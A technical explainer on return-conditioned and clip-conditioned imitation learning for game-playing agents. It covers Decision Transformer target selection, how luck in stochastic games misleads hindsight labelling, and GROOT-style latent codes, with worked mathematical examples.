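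Hindsight labelling also doesn't train the network to prioritise one target over another. The user may regard the cost as a strict limit and the reward as a wish, but in training both are labels that describe what happened. If the two targets conflict, the recordings and the network determine which one the agent misses.

Wachi and colleagues correct the targets after trial games by fitting a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function and how uncertain each estimate is. It predicts the actual reward and cost for target pairs that the agent hasn't tried. They search cautiously for a better pair, so that the expected cost stays within the limit even during the trials. They prove that, with high probability, this search finds a nearly optimal pair without breaking the limit. For example, if the policy tends to exceed its cost target, a user with a cost limit of 10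 might end up entering a target of 7.

### Letting the model choose a plausible return

The agent can also choose its own target from a forecast of its likely score. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small puzzle where the goal was to find short paths through a network of points. Their model was trained only on random walks. They weighted its forecast of the remaining path length toward short paths, and the model then generated paths close to the shortest possible.

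Lee and colleagues applied the idea to 41 Atari games with a single network, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. They changed the order of the tokens so that the network sees the screen first, then predicts the return and then the action. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Forecast the probability of each possible remaining return, in whole numbers from −20 to 100.
2. Increase the probabilities of the high returns.
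3. Draw a return from the adjusted probabilities.
4. Choose an action with this return as the request.

Step 2 multiplies the forecast by an exponential bonus:

$$p(R) \;\propto\; P(R \mid \text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 10$ and a range from −20 to 100, every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by about 2.7. A return with a forecast probability of zero still has zero weight, so the agent prefers high returns only among those forecast as possible.

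The agent draws a fresh return at each step, so it doesn't need a countdown. In the 60-second game, a good forecast with 2 seconds left would give no weight to returns above 2 points, whatever the agent's target was at the start. The method beat plain behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Its average score across the games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters, was about 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the training data.

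However, the bonus can magnify a small mistake in the forecast. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 79.9% to 20 points, 20% to 44 points and 0.1% to 92 points, although nobody could score 92. The bonus changes these probabilities to about 30%, 55% and 15%, so the agent requests an impossible score about once every seven steps.

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found signs of this problem in the published model. In two games they plotted, the model could choose targets between 60 and 100, although no recorded run of those games had a return in that range. The upper limit of 100 applies to all the games, including those where the recorded returns are all far below it.

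Their method keeps the trained network and changes how the agent chooses a return. They first replace the exponential bonus with a count from the recordings of each game:

$$E(R) = \frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)}$$

where $N(R)$ is the number of recorded runs with return $R$, and $n_{\text{expert}}(R)$ is the number of those that count as expert play. They take the last 10% of a DQN agent's training runs as expert. If 10 recorded runs scored 30 and 6 of them were from this final stretch, $E(30)$ is 0.6. In the game Amidar, this share is highest at middling returns, so a bonus that always favours the highest number would be wrong there.

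They then correct the network's forecast. During the first 20 steps of a game, they compare it with the distribution of recorded returns, using the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This divergence plus 1 is $\alpha$. From then on, the agent draws its target from probabilities given by

$$\log p(R) = \log E(R) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log P(R \mid \text{history}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\log\frac{N(R)}{N_{\text{total}}} + \text{constant}$$

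If the forecast matches the recordings, $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent uses the forecast alone. If $\alpha$ is 2, the forecast and the recordings count equally.

Tatematsu and Wachi tested the method on 39 games, with 50 plays of each. On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1, the average across games, excluding the extremes, rose from 1.35 to 1.73. Scores improved by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. In Breakout the score rose from 8.5 to 11.3, but in Frostbite it fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Correcting the forecast alone raised the average only to 1.37, while using the expert counts alone raised it to 1.61.

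The correction seems better suited to requests that are impossible from the start of a game than to those that become impossible later. $N(R)$ counts the returns of whole games, so it doesn't fall as time runs out. With 2 seconds left in the 60-second game, a total of 40 would still count as common. The network's forecast has to rule it out, and a large $\alpha$ reduces the forecast's influence.

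Both methods choose a high target for the user. Tatematsu and Wachi suggest that minor changes would also produce medium-level play. One way would be to count runs at the desired level instead of expert runs. They haven't tested this, and the recordings would still need to include enough play at that level.

### Checking each action against the target

Another approach keeps the user's target but doesn't rely on the network to respond to it correctly. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a system called Doctor, which estimates the value of each action before choosing one. An action's value is the expected return if the agent takes it and then continues as well as possible, choosing only among actions whose values it can estimate reliably. They define a target as feasible if some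 available action has a value equal or arbitrarily close to it.

At each step, Doctor does the following:

1. Draw several target returns at random from a narrow range around the return-to-go.
2. Generate a candidate action for each of them.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate with a second output of the same network.
4. Play the candidate whose value is closest to the original return-to-go.
5. Subtract the reward and repeat.

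If the request is above all the estimated values, this rule picks the highest-valued candidate, and if it is below them all, the lowest. An excessive request therefore leads the agent to play for a high score. For a single decision, Pei and colleagues prove that

$$|g - Q^*(a)| \;\le\; \rho + 2\varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the return-to-go, $Q^*(a)$ is the true value of the chosen action, $\rho$ is the distance from $g$ to the nearest true value among the candidates, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates. The error counts twice because the estimates can make the chosen action look better than it is and the best candidate look worse. Generating more candidates can reduce $\rho$ but not $\varepsilon$. The bound also doesn't cover a whole game, where the errors of many steps can accumulate.

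Their definition of feasibility excludes some scores that the player can reach. In the coin game, taking the first coin has a value of 4 and leaving it a value of 3, because both values assume that the player takes all the later coins. A target of 1 therefore counts as infeasible at the start, although the player can easily finish with 1 point. With accurate values, Doctor's rule would still reach this target by leaving the first three coins and taking the last one, so the agent would play badly for most of the game and perfectly at the end. The trained system may behave somewhat differently, because it learns its values from the actions that followed in the recordings, not from perfect play.

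Pei and colleagues tested Doctor on recordings of a hopping robot and a walking robot, after removing the highest-scoring runs. Doctor's returns stayed closer to the requested returns than the Decision Transformer's did, even when the request was near or above the highest return left in the recordings. On medium recordings of the walking robot, removing the value check raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6. The check added little delay because the network processes all the candidates at once. A decision took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the Decision Transformer.

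An agent can still miss a low target. In a maze where the reward depends on the distance to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2 in single example runs. The agent receives some reward at each of the 300 steps, however far it is from the goal. To collect only 10, it would have to stay about 3.4 units away on average, and the maze may be too small for that.

Doctor doesn't reject impossible requests either, but a developer could use its value estimates as a warning. With 2 seconds left in the 60-second game, the best action has a value of 2 but the return-to-go is 21, so the agent can't meet the request. The same warning would be misleading for low targets. At the start of the coin game, the lowest value is 3 and the target is 1, but the agent can finish with exactly 1 point.

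## When a high score came from luck

A recorded return or a clip of a good run reflects both the player's actions and luck. Hindsight labelling doesn't separate the two, so a policy trained on the labels may copy gambles that happened to succeed. This problem rarely shows up in the usual experiments because, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*, the same actions nearly always have the same results in Atari games and robot simulations. An agent can therefore often repeat a good run by repeating its actions, but that doesn't work against an unpredictable opponent or in a puzzle that adds random tiles.

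### A gamble that pays half the time

Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that consists of one move. Action $a_2$ always pays 1 point. Action $a_1$ pays 1 point or loses 6, with equal chance. Action $a_0$ is a worse gamble, which can also pay off but never pays exactly 1 point. The recorded players chose at random. Bayes' rule gives the imitator's choices for a target of 1 point:

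| Action | Average payout | Share of recorded games | Chance of paying exactly 1 | Product | Probability if the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | −5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The imitator therefore gambles in a third of its games, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

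although it could have had 1 point every time. Five games in six do end with exactly 1 point, because the gamble pays half the time. The sixth ends with −6.

Setting a higher target score makes things worse. No other action can yield the score that $a_0$ gives on a win, so an imitator that targets that score always picks $a_0$ and loses 5 points on average.

### Why more recordings do not help

In 100,000 recorded games, $a_1$ scores 1 point about 16,700 times and $a_2$ about 33,300 times. In a million games, the counts are about 167,000 and 333,000. The share of $a_1$ is still a third, so with more data the network only learns the same bad policy more precisely. The games in which $a_1$ lost 6 points are also in the file, but they have a different label, so $a_1$ wins in every example for a target of 1 point.

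The imitator's behavior depends on how often the recorded players chose each action. If they had chosen $a_1$ in 90% of games and $a_2$ in the other 10%, the imitator would choose $a_1$ with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and score about −1.9 on average.

Paster and colleagues saw the same pattern in a short version of the puzzle 2048, where the player slides tiles to merge equal numbers and wins by making a 128. Their return-conditioned agent did no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than when trained on 5% of them.

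Brandfonbrener and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory. They bound the gap between the trained agent and the best possible policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded runs, so sixteen times as many runs would halve it. Another part is proportional to $\varepsilon H^2/\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an action has an unusual result, $H$ is the length of the game, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded runs with the requested return. More runs would leave this part unchanged.

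### When imitation gives near-optimal play

The three conditions that limit how far an imitator falls short of its target (coverage of the requested return, near-determinism and a consistent countdown) also lead to near-optimal play if the target is well chosen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that some request then brings the agent's average return within

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2$$

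of the best possible. If the game has no randomness after the starting state, the gap is zero when the user asks for the highest attainable return. Small examples show what can go wrong when a condition fails.

Suppose a player can take a sure 0.99 points or a lottery ticket that wins 1 point once in a hundred games, and that recorded players chose each equally often. An imitator with a target of 1 always takes the ticket, because only the ticket ever produced a score of 1. It averages 0.01 points. The user could fix this by setting the target to 0.99.

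In another game, no target score makes the agent reliably choose the good action. That action scores 1 point 99% of the time and 0 otherwise, but the recorded players chose it in only 1% of games. In the other 99%, they chose the bad action, which scores 1 point 1% of the time and 0 otherwise. The two actions therefore account for equal shares of the games that scored 1 (0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01), so an imitator with a target of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5 points. With a target of 0, it nearly always chooses the bad action.

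Lucky accidents explain a large share of the recorded runs that have the requested return, even though each action in these games has its usual result at least 99 times in 100. This is because the requested return is about as rare in the recordings as the accidents are. If half of the recorded runs had the requested return, the gap in a one-move game would be at most 0.05 points with the same 1% chance of an accident.

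Poor coverage can cause problems even in a game without luck. In the deterministic game that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use to show how many recordings an imitator may need, the better opening leads to rewards of 1 point, but the recorded players took the rewarding action only 10% of the time. The worse opening leads to rewards of half a point, and the players took the rewarding action half the time. A total of 3 points is therefore about 16 times as likely after the worse opening ($0.25^3$ against $0.1^3$). Only totals that the worse opening can't reach indicate the better one, and almost no recorded run has such a total. This is a problem for a user who wants the highest score, but not for one who wants 3 points, since either opening can produce them.

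The countdown matters in even simpler games. Suppose a player passes two coins worth 1 point each, the recorded players took each coin half the time, and the target is 1. If a programming error lowers the target to 0 after the first coin whether or not the agent took it, the agent always leaves the second coin. It takes the first coin only half the time, so it averages 0.5 points, even though the game has no randomness and the recordings include every possible total.

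### Training again on lucky outcomes

Upside-down reinforcement learning trains an agent repeatedly on its own attempts. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove that in a wide class of random games, later rounds of this training don't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Their commands specify a state for the agent to reach and the number of steps in which to reach it. If the state includes the score, a command can also specify a return.

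Their example has one move and two possible final states, 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to state 1, and action 1 does the reverse. The command asks for each state equally often. The best policy always picks the action with the same number as the requested state, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose training starts from this policy and plays 1,000 games:

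| Command | Action taken | Games ending in state 0 | Games ending in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach state 0 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Reach state 1 | 1 | 200 | 300 |

Hindsight labelling ignores the original command and looks only at where each game ended. Of the 500 games that ended in state 0, 300 used action 0 and 200 used action 1. The next policy therefore picks action 0 only 60% of the time when it has to reach state 0, and its success rate falls to

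$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The figure stays at 52% in further rounds of training, and an agent that starts by choosing at random also ends up at 52%. So "diverge" in the title means that training moves away from the best policy, even though it soon settles.

The drop comes from failed attempts. When an agent aims for state 1 but lands in state 0 by bad luck, the attempt becomes an example of action 1 reaching state 0. In a deterministic game, that example would be correct, because the action would lead there again. More generally, Štrupl and colleagues show that training can't converge on the best policy if two commands for the last step need different actions but every action has some chance of fulfilling either command.

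Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, give more reassuring results for games with very little randomness. They prove that training converges to optimal policies in deterministic games. They also prove that, after any fixed number of rounds, the success rate in a slightly random game is close to the rate without the randomness. For training that continues indefinitely, they prove near-optimal behaviour only in two special cases, one of which requires the deterministic game to have a single best policy. They prove a general result for a version that mixes some random play into every new policy. This version closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer, which continues to train on its own games.

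In games that are already random, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the success rate jump. In the lottery examples of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the useful recordings become rarer as the randomness decreases, so these examples don't contradict the results for nearly deterministic games. Both papers by Štrupl and co-authors assume a finite game, unlimited data and a network that fits the data exactly, so the failures they describe come from the method itself.

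### Labelling runs with a group average

One repair keeps the training method and changes the label. Paster and colleagues prove that an imitator with a memory of the game so far can reliably achieve an outcome that appears in the recordings only if knowing the outcome says nothing extra about chance:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

where $I(\tau)$ is the label of the run $\tau$ and $z$ is the requested label. A return of 1 in the gambling game fails this test, because $a_1$ always wins in the runs with that label and only half the time in the real game. A label that groups the runs by action passes it. The average returns of these groups are −5, −2.5 and 1, so a request for an average of 1 now leads only to $a_2$.

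In a longer game, it is less obvious which runs belong together. Their method, ESPER, learns the groups:

1. A network assigns each run to a group. Another network uses the group to predict the next state, and training adjusts the groups to make these predictions worse. The groups must still help to predict the player's actions, which prevents all the runs from ending up in one group.
2. A network learns the average return of each group.
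3. The policy learns by hindsight labelling, with the group average as the label.

They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that estimates the value of actions from recordings. The table gives the best average return after tuning the target, where 1 is the highest possible:

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
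| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a near-perfect player, and the other half from one that only drops pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. Both players' wins get the same label, so a return-conditioned agent learns to copy some of the wins that relied on luck. A simpler network without a transformer was affected more and scored only 0.24, while ESPER scored 0.99 with either network.

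The size of the gap probably depends on the recordings, since an ordinary Decision Transformer did much better on 2048 in the later tests by Wang and colleagues.

For a user who wants a set level of play, the range of levels an agent can reach matters more than its best score. In the game 2048, ESPER could win anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time, depending on the target, and its average stayed close to that target. In Connect Four, it could win or lose as the target required.

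With group averages as labels, a target score also becomes a request for an average over many games. In the earlier one-move game, an imitator trained on ordinary return labels and given a target of 5 chooses action A, which always scores 5. With group averages, action B is also labeled 5, although it scores either 0 or 10. The agent may then pick either action, and half of its games could miss the target by 5 points. Group averages can therefore make single games less accurate even as they correct the average.

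ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of what happens next, and its results can vary because the same recordings can be grouped in many ways. In deterministic games, every run can form its own group, which makes the labels the same as ordinary returns. On nine sets of robot recordings, ESPER performed broadly like the Decision Transformer, doing better on some and worse on others.

### Removing luck from the instruction

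In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) criticise the group average for merging different kinds of play that have the same average return. They add that ESPER accounts for chance in what happens next but not for chance in the rewards. Their method replaces the return with a latent code $z$ that summarises how the rest of the run went.

Their example offers a sure 10 points or a 1% chance of 100. A policy with a target of 100 takes the gamble and averages 1 point. A latent code could cause the same mistake if it recorded that the gamble had paid, so they require

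$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$. MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the history, the state and the action are known, the code must reveal nothing about the next reward or the next state. It may still describe the player's later actions, which the agent can reproduce. In practice, training adds a penalty for forbidden information, so the code satisfies the requirement only approximately.

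The user can't type in such a code, so the agent chooses one before play:

1. Draw a number of possible codes, given the starting state.
2. Estimate the average return $V(z)$ of the recorded runs that match each code.
3. Play the whole game with the code that has the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the agent's true average return, provided that the two requirements hold exactly, that the recordings follow the same probabilities as the game, and that the networks make no errors. Their procedure always picks the code with the highest estimate, but the theorem would also cover an agent that picks the code whose estimate is closest to a target score.

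They tested the method on the game in which a rarely chosen action nearly always earns a reward and a frequently chosen one rarely does. With 1,000 recorded games, their agent came close to the best possible average reward at every setting they tried. The return-conditioned agent chose the two actions equally often, as Bayes' rule predicts.

They also used FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid and often slides sideways. The recordings came from a trained agent that made random moves with a set probability. When that probability was 0.3, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 0.5, their method did better however slippery the ice was. At 0.7, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behaviour cloning, while their method still did reasonably well. Their method also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random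 disturbances, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

### What imitating success optimises

The counterexamples show that imitators don't always find the best policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what they find instead. He studies *success conditioning*, in which a policy learns to act as the recorded players did in successful runs:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

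Here $\pi_0$ is the recorded players' policy, $Q(s,a)$ is their success rate after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is their overall success rate from that state. If success means finishing with the target return, this is the imitator's formula.

Russo proves that $\pi_+$ is the exact solution to an optimisation problem: improve on the recorded players as much as possible without moving too far from their policy. He measures the improvement by how much better the new policy's actions are in the states that the recorded players visited, assuming that they take over again afterwards. The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*:

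$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The denominator increases the penalty for favouring rare actions. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 to the distance, while raising it from 1% to 11% adds 1.

The recordings also determine how far the policy may move. The limit comes from the *action-influence*, which measures how much the success rate varies with the player's choice:

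$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{average of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

with actions drawn from $\pi_0$. At every state, the relative improvement from using $\pi_+$ for one action, the distance it moves and the action-influence are all exactly equal.

The two-action game of Štrupl and colleagues makes this easy to check. The two actions have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so for players who choose at random, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation across actions is 0.1. The action-influence is $(0.1/0.5)^2 = 0.04$, so the success rate should rise by 4%, from 0.50 to 0.52, which matches the value found earlier.

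Russo calls the method conservative because it changes little when the choice of action has little effect on success. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and players choose them equally often, success conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%, so the method closes only 1% of the gap. But it never lowers the success rate if it reproduces $\pi_+$ exactly.

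The fall from 60% to 52% in the two-action game is consistent with this guarantee, because hindsight labelling pools games played under both commands. In the pooled games, players choose each action half the time and end in state 0 half the time. Training improves on that pooled rate of 50%, reaching 52%, but the original policy reached 60% because it chose its actions based on the commanded state.

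### When the target is a poor stand-in for a good average

The guarantee applies to whatever counts as success, which may not be what the user cares about. In the gambling game, the recorded players average about −2.17 points. Imitating the games that scored 1 point raises the average to −0.17, still below the best policy's average. Imitating the games in which $a_0$ won its prize makes that prize more frequent but lowers the average to −5.

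Russo describes a way of defining success that keeps the average return as the goal. Scale the returns to between 0 and 1, then mark each run as a success with a probability equal to its return, so that a run with 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting. The success rate then equals the average return, so success conditioning can't lower the average. Developers more often count every run above some threshold as a success. For a single decision, he shows that

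$$\frac{\text{improvement with the threshold}}{\text{improvement with the faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}} \times \text{correlation}$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)$ is the action-influence when success means passing the threshold. The correlation compares how the two definitions rank the actions. A threshold can separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but it can also favour the wrong actions.

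His example has 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1, and the other reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable action and works much better than the faithful labels. A very high threshold favours the erratic actions, because they are more likely to give almost 1, and the average reward falls below that of the recorded players. This is the same error as in the lottery and gambling games.

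Without playing a new game, a developer can measure how much the trained policy differs from the recorded players. If the difference is small, the training has achieved little. A large difference is harder to interpret, because a policy that imitates $a_0$'s lucky wins differs greatly from random play but loses more than twice as much.

The guarantee is more useful to someone who wants a particular score as often as possible, because that score is then the real goal. In the gambling game, the recorded players finish with exactly 1 point half the time, and the imitator does so five times in six. In any game, the imitator hits the target score at least as often as the recorded players if the conditioning is exact and the state includes the points so far. A trained network only approximates this policy, and Russo leaves open whether repeated rounds of success conditioning would eventually find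 the best policy.

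## How a gameplay clip is turned into a level of play

A reference clip has no score label, so the agent has to infer the level of play from the screens. Points visible on the screen don't help much if the clip can start anywhere in a game.

The agent's game will also differ from the one in the clip. In Breakout, the clip may show a ball falling to the left below a full wall, while the agent faces a ball falling to the right with half the bricks gone. Copying the paddle movements would be useless, so the agent has to play as the player in the clip would in the same position.

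### From frames to a latent code

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to follow clips in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build and fight in a world made of blocks. Their training uses no labels and starts from the problem of predicting what happens next in a recording. Suppose a player with an axe stands in front of a tree, and recorded players either chop the tree or walk past it. The next frames depend on how the game responds to each action and on whether this player is chopping or walking past. The game always responds in the same way, so a network that has learned those responses needs only a code for what the player is doing to predict the frames.

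In symbols, GROOT maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(\text{future} \mid \text{past}, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{whole clip}) \,\|\, p(z \mid \text{past})\big)$$

where $z$ is the latent code. Because the rules of the game are fixed, predicting the future frames comes down to predicting the player's actions, so the first term becomes a behaviour cloning loss. For each recorded stretch of 128 frames, the training does the following:

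1. An image network turns each frame into a vector.
2. A transformer, the *encoder*, reads all 128 vectors at once, together with an extra token that collects a summary of the clip.
3. Two small layers turn the summary into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over codes.
4. The training draws one code at random from this distribution.
5. The policy, a second transformer, predicts the recorded action at each frame from the code and the frames up to that moment.
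6. The training adjusts all the networks to reduce the loss.

At play time, the user supplies a clip, and the agent uses the mean of the distribution as its code. The policy now receives frames from its own game.

When Cai and colleagues summarised a clip with three tokens instead of one, the agent did worse on five of six Minecraft tasks. For example, the average height of the pillars it built fell from 37.6 to 13.3. The researchers suspect that a larger code space generalises less well.

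GROOT-2, the same group's later agent, keeps this plan but uses the code differently. Its image network divides each frame into 49 patches, and the code determines how much weight each patch gets when the policy condenses the frame into a single vector. The same Breakout screen can therefore produce a different vector depending on whether the code is an expert's or a beginner's.

### The loss for unlabelled play

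For a recording without a label, GROOT-2 minimises

$$L_{\text{dem}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid o_{1:N})}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z)\right] + \beta_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(z \mid o_{1:N}) \,\|\, e(z \mid o_1)\big)$$

where $o_{1:N}$ are the frames of the clip, $a_t$ is the recorded action, $e$ is the encoder, $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta_1$ is 0.1.

The first term, the cloning loss, encourages the encoder to put into the code anything that helps the policy predict the player's actions. The second term compares the encoder's distribution of codes for the whole clip with its distribution for the first frame alone. It penalises the encoder for whatever the rest of the clip adds to the code.

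A code that consists of a single number shows how the penalty works. Suppose the first frame gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the whole clip gives mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty before weighting is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln \sigma + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1}{2}$$

The KL penalty, measured against a standard normal distribution, is about 0.8 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training samples the code at random from its distribution, so a narrower distribution transmits the code more precisely but increases the penalty. Rough information, such as whether the player is good or bad, adds little to the penalty. Fine detail adds more, so it is worth encoding only if it reduces the cloning loss enough to offset the increase.

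In the earlier Minecraft experiments, Cai and colleagues trained GROOT with and without this penalty. With the penalty, the agent collected twice as much seagrass and one and a half times as much wood, but it improved little at using a bow. This pattern fits the idea that a restricted code transfers better to new situations, because collecting requires the agent to navigate terrain that the clip didn't show, whereas shooting an arrow is much the same anywhere. These results are averages over only ten games each.

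### Codes that store the actions or nothing at all

During training, the clip and the policy's game are the same recording. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy repeats the player's actions, so a code that lists those actions one by one works very well as an instruction. The encoder also has the information to produce such a list. OpenAI trained a Minecraft model that recovers over 95% of a player's actions from the frames before and after them, and GROOT's encoder also receives those frames because it processes the whole clip.

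Cai and colleagues call this failure *mechanical imitation*. They illustrate it with a clip in which a Minecraft player walks forward and mines a diamond. In the agent's world, lava lies in the way. A policy that copies the player's movements walks into the lava, while one that pursues the clip's goal goes around it and reaches the diamond. In Breakout, a mechanical imitator given an expert's clip would repeat the expert's paddle movements even though the ball is somewhere else, and would therefore score like a beginner.

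The opposite failure is *posterior collapse*. The encoder produces the same distribution for the whole clip as for its first frame, the penalty falls to zero, and the policy learns to act without using the code. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) notes that this often happens when the network that uses the code is very flexible. According to *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023), researchers usually blame both this flexibility and the KL penalty.

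During training, GROOT-2's policy receives the earlier frames of each recording. In Breakout, a few clumsy misses in those frames would reveal a weak player, so a code that also identifies the player as weak adds little. When the agent plays by itself, however, the earlier frames show its own play, and only the code indicates which level the user wants.

Cai and colleagues place the two failures at the ends of a scale,

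$$R = \frac{\text{cloning loss}}{\text{cloning loss} + \text{KL term}}$$

Mechanical imitation drives the cloning loss towards 0, which brings $R$ towards 0 as well. Collapse removes the KL term, which leaves $R$ at 1. A useful code lies somewhere in between, but the loss doesn't determine where.

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) explains why. It studies networks that compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it, using a loss with the same two terms. If the networks are powerful enough, each unit of information in the code lowers the reconstruction loss by one unit and raises the KL term by one unit. With equal weights, the total loss is therefore the same whether the code stores everything, nothing or any amount in between.

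A low loss does not prove that a network has learned a useful code. One experiment used artificial data that depended on a hidden variable with two values. An ideal code would have contained 0.5 units of information about the data. A network trained with the ordinary loss reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, yet its code contained only 0.0002 units. With a loss that targeted 0.5 units, the same network learned a code with 0.4999 units, which separated the two values almost perfectly.

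Requiring an encoder to store a set amount of information worked because the data contained only one thing worth storing. A gameplay clip contains many, including the player's skill, their style and the path of the ball, and an encoder could meet the requirement by storing any of them.

When the KL term has a weight below 1, storing more information in the code can lower the total loss instead of leaving it unchanged. Suppose a policy conditioned only on the player's level gives each recorded action a probability of 30%. Its cloning loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.2$ per frame, or about 154 over 128 frames. In the idealised case of Alemi and colleagues, a code that also stored the actions would remove this loss and add 154 to the KL term. With GROOT-2's weight of 0.1, the added penalty is only about 15, so the total loss falls by about 139. The loss therefore favours such a code, though real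 networks may fail to find it or lack the capacity for it.

### Labels for a minority of the runs

Cai and colleagues had found that GROOT was quite sensitive to the choice of clip. They suggested that codes learned without supervision may not match what a person means by a clip, and left the problem for later work. *GROOT-1.5* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then presented an agent that learns mostly from unlabelled recordings, with a smaller labelled set, and accepts a clip, a text or an expected return as its instruction. GROOT-2 develops this approach.

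In the Atari training data, 30% of the runs are labelled with their normalised return. The other 70% include only the screens and actions. The original recordings include every reward, so all the runs could have been labelled. Withholding most of the labels imitates the more common situation where people have to write the labels by hand, as with descriptions of Minecraft play.

A small network turns the return into a vector. This vector passes through the same transformer that encodes clips, with a marker that shows which kind of instruction it is, and the output is again a distribution over codes. For a labelled run, the training minimises

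$$L_{\text{lab}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid w)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z)\right] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{sg}[e(z \mid w)]}\big[\log e(z \mid o_{1:N})\big]$$

where $w$ is the label, here the return, and $\beta_2$ is also 0.1.

The first term is again a cloning loss, but the code now comes from the label. The label is a return, which doesn't record when the player moved left or right, so the code cannot contain a list of actions. The policy can reduce the loss only by combining the level with what is on the screen, as in the hindsight labelling of earlier return-conditioned agents.

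The second term trains the clip's code to match the label's code. Training samples codes from the label's distribution and adjusts the encoder to make those codes more likely given the clip. The symbol sg stands for *stop gradient*, which prevents this term from changing the label's distribution, so only the clip's code adapts.

Suppose each code is a single number, and the label gives a distribution with a mean of 1 while the clip gives one with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of $-\log e(z \mid o_{1:N})$ is then about 8.7. If the clip's mean moves to 1, the two distributions match and the average falls to about 0.7, the lowest value possible for this label.

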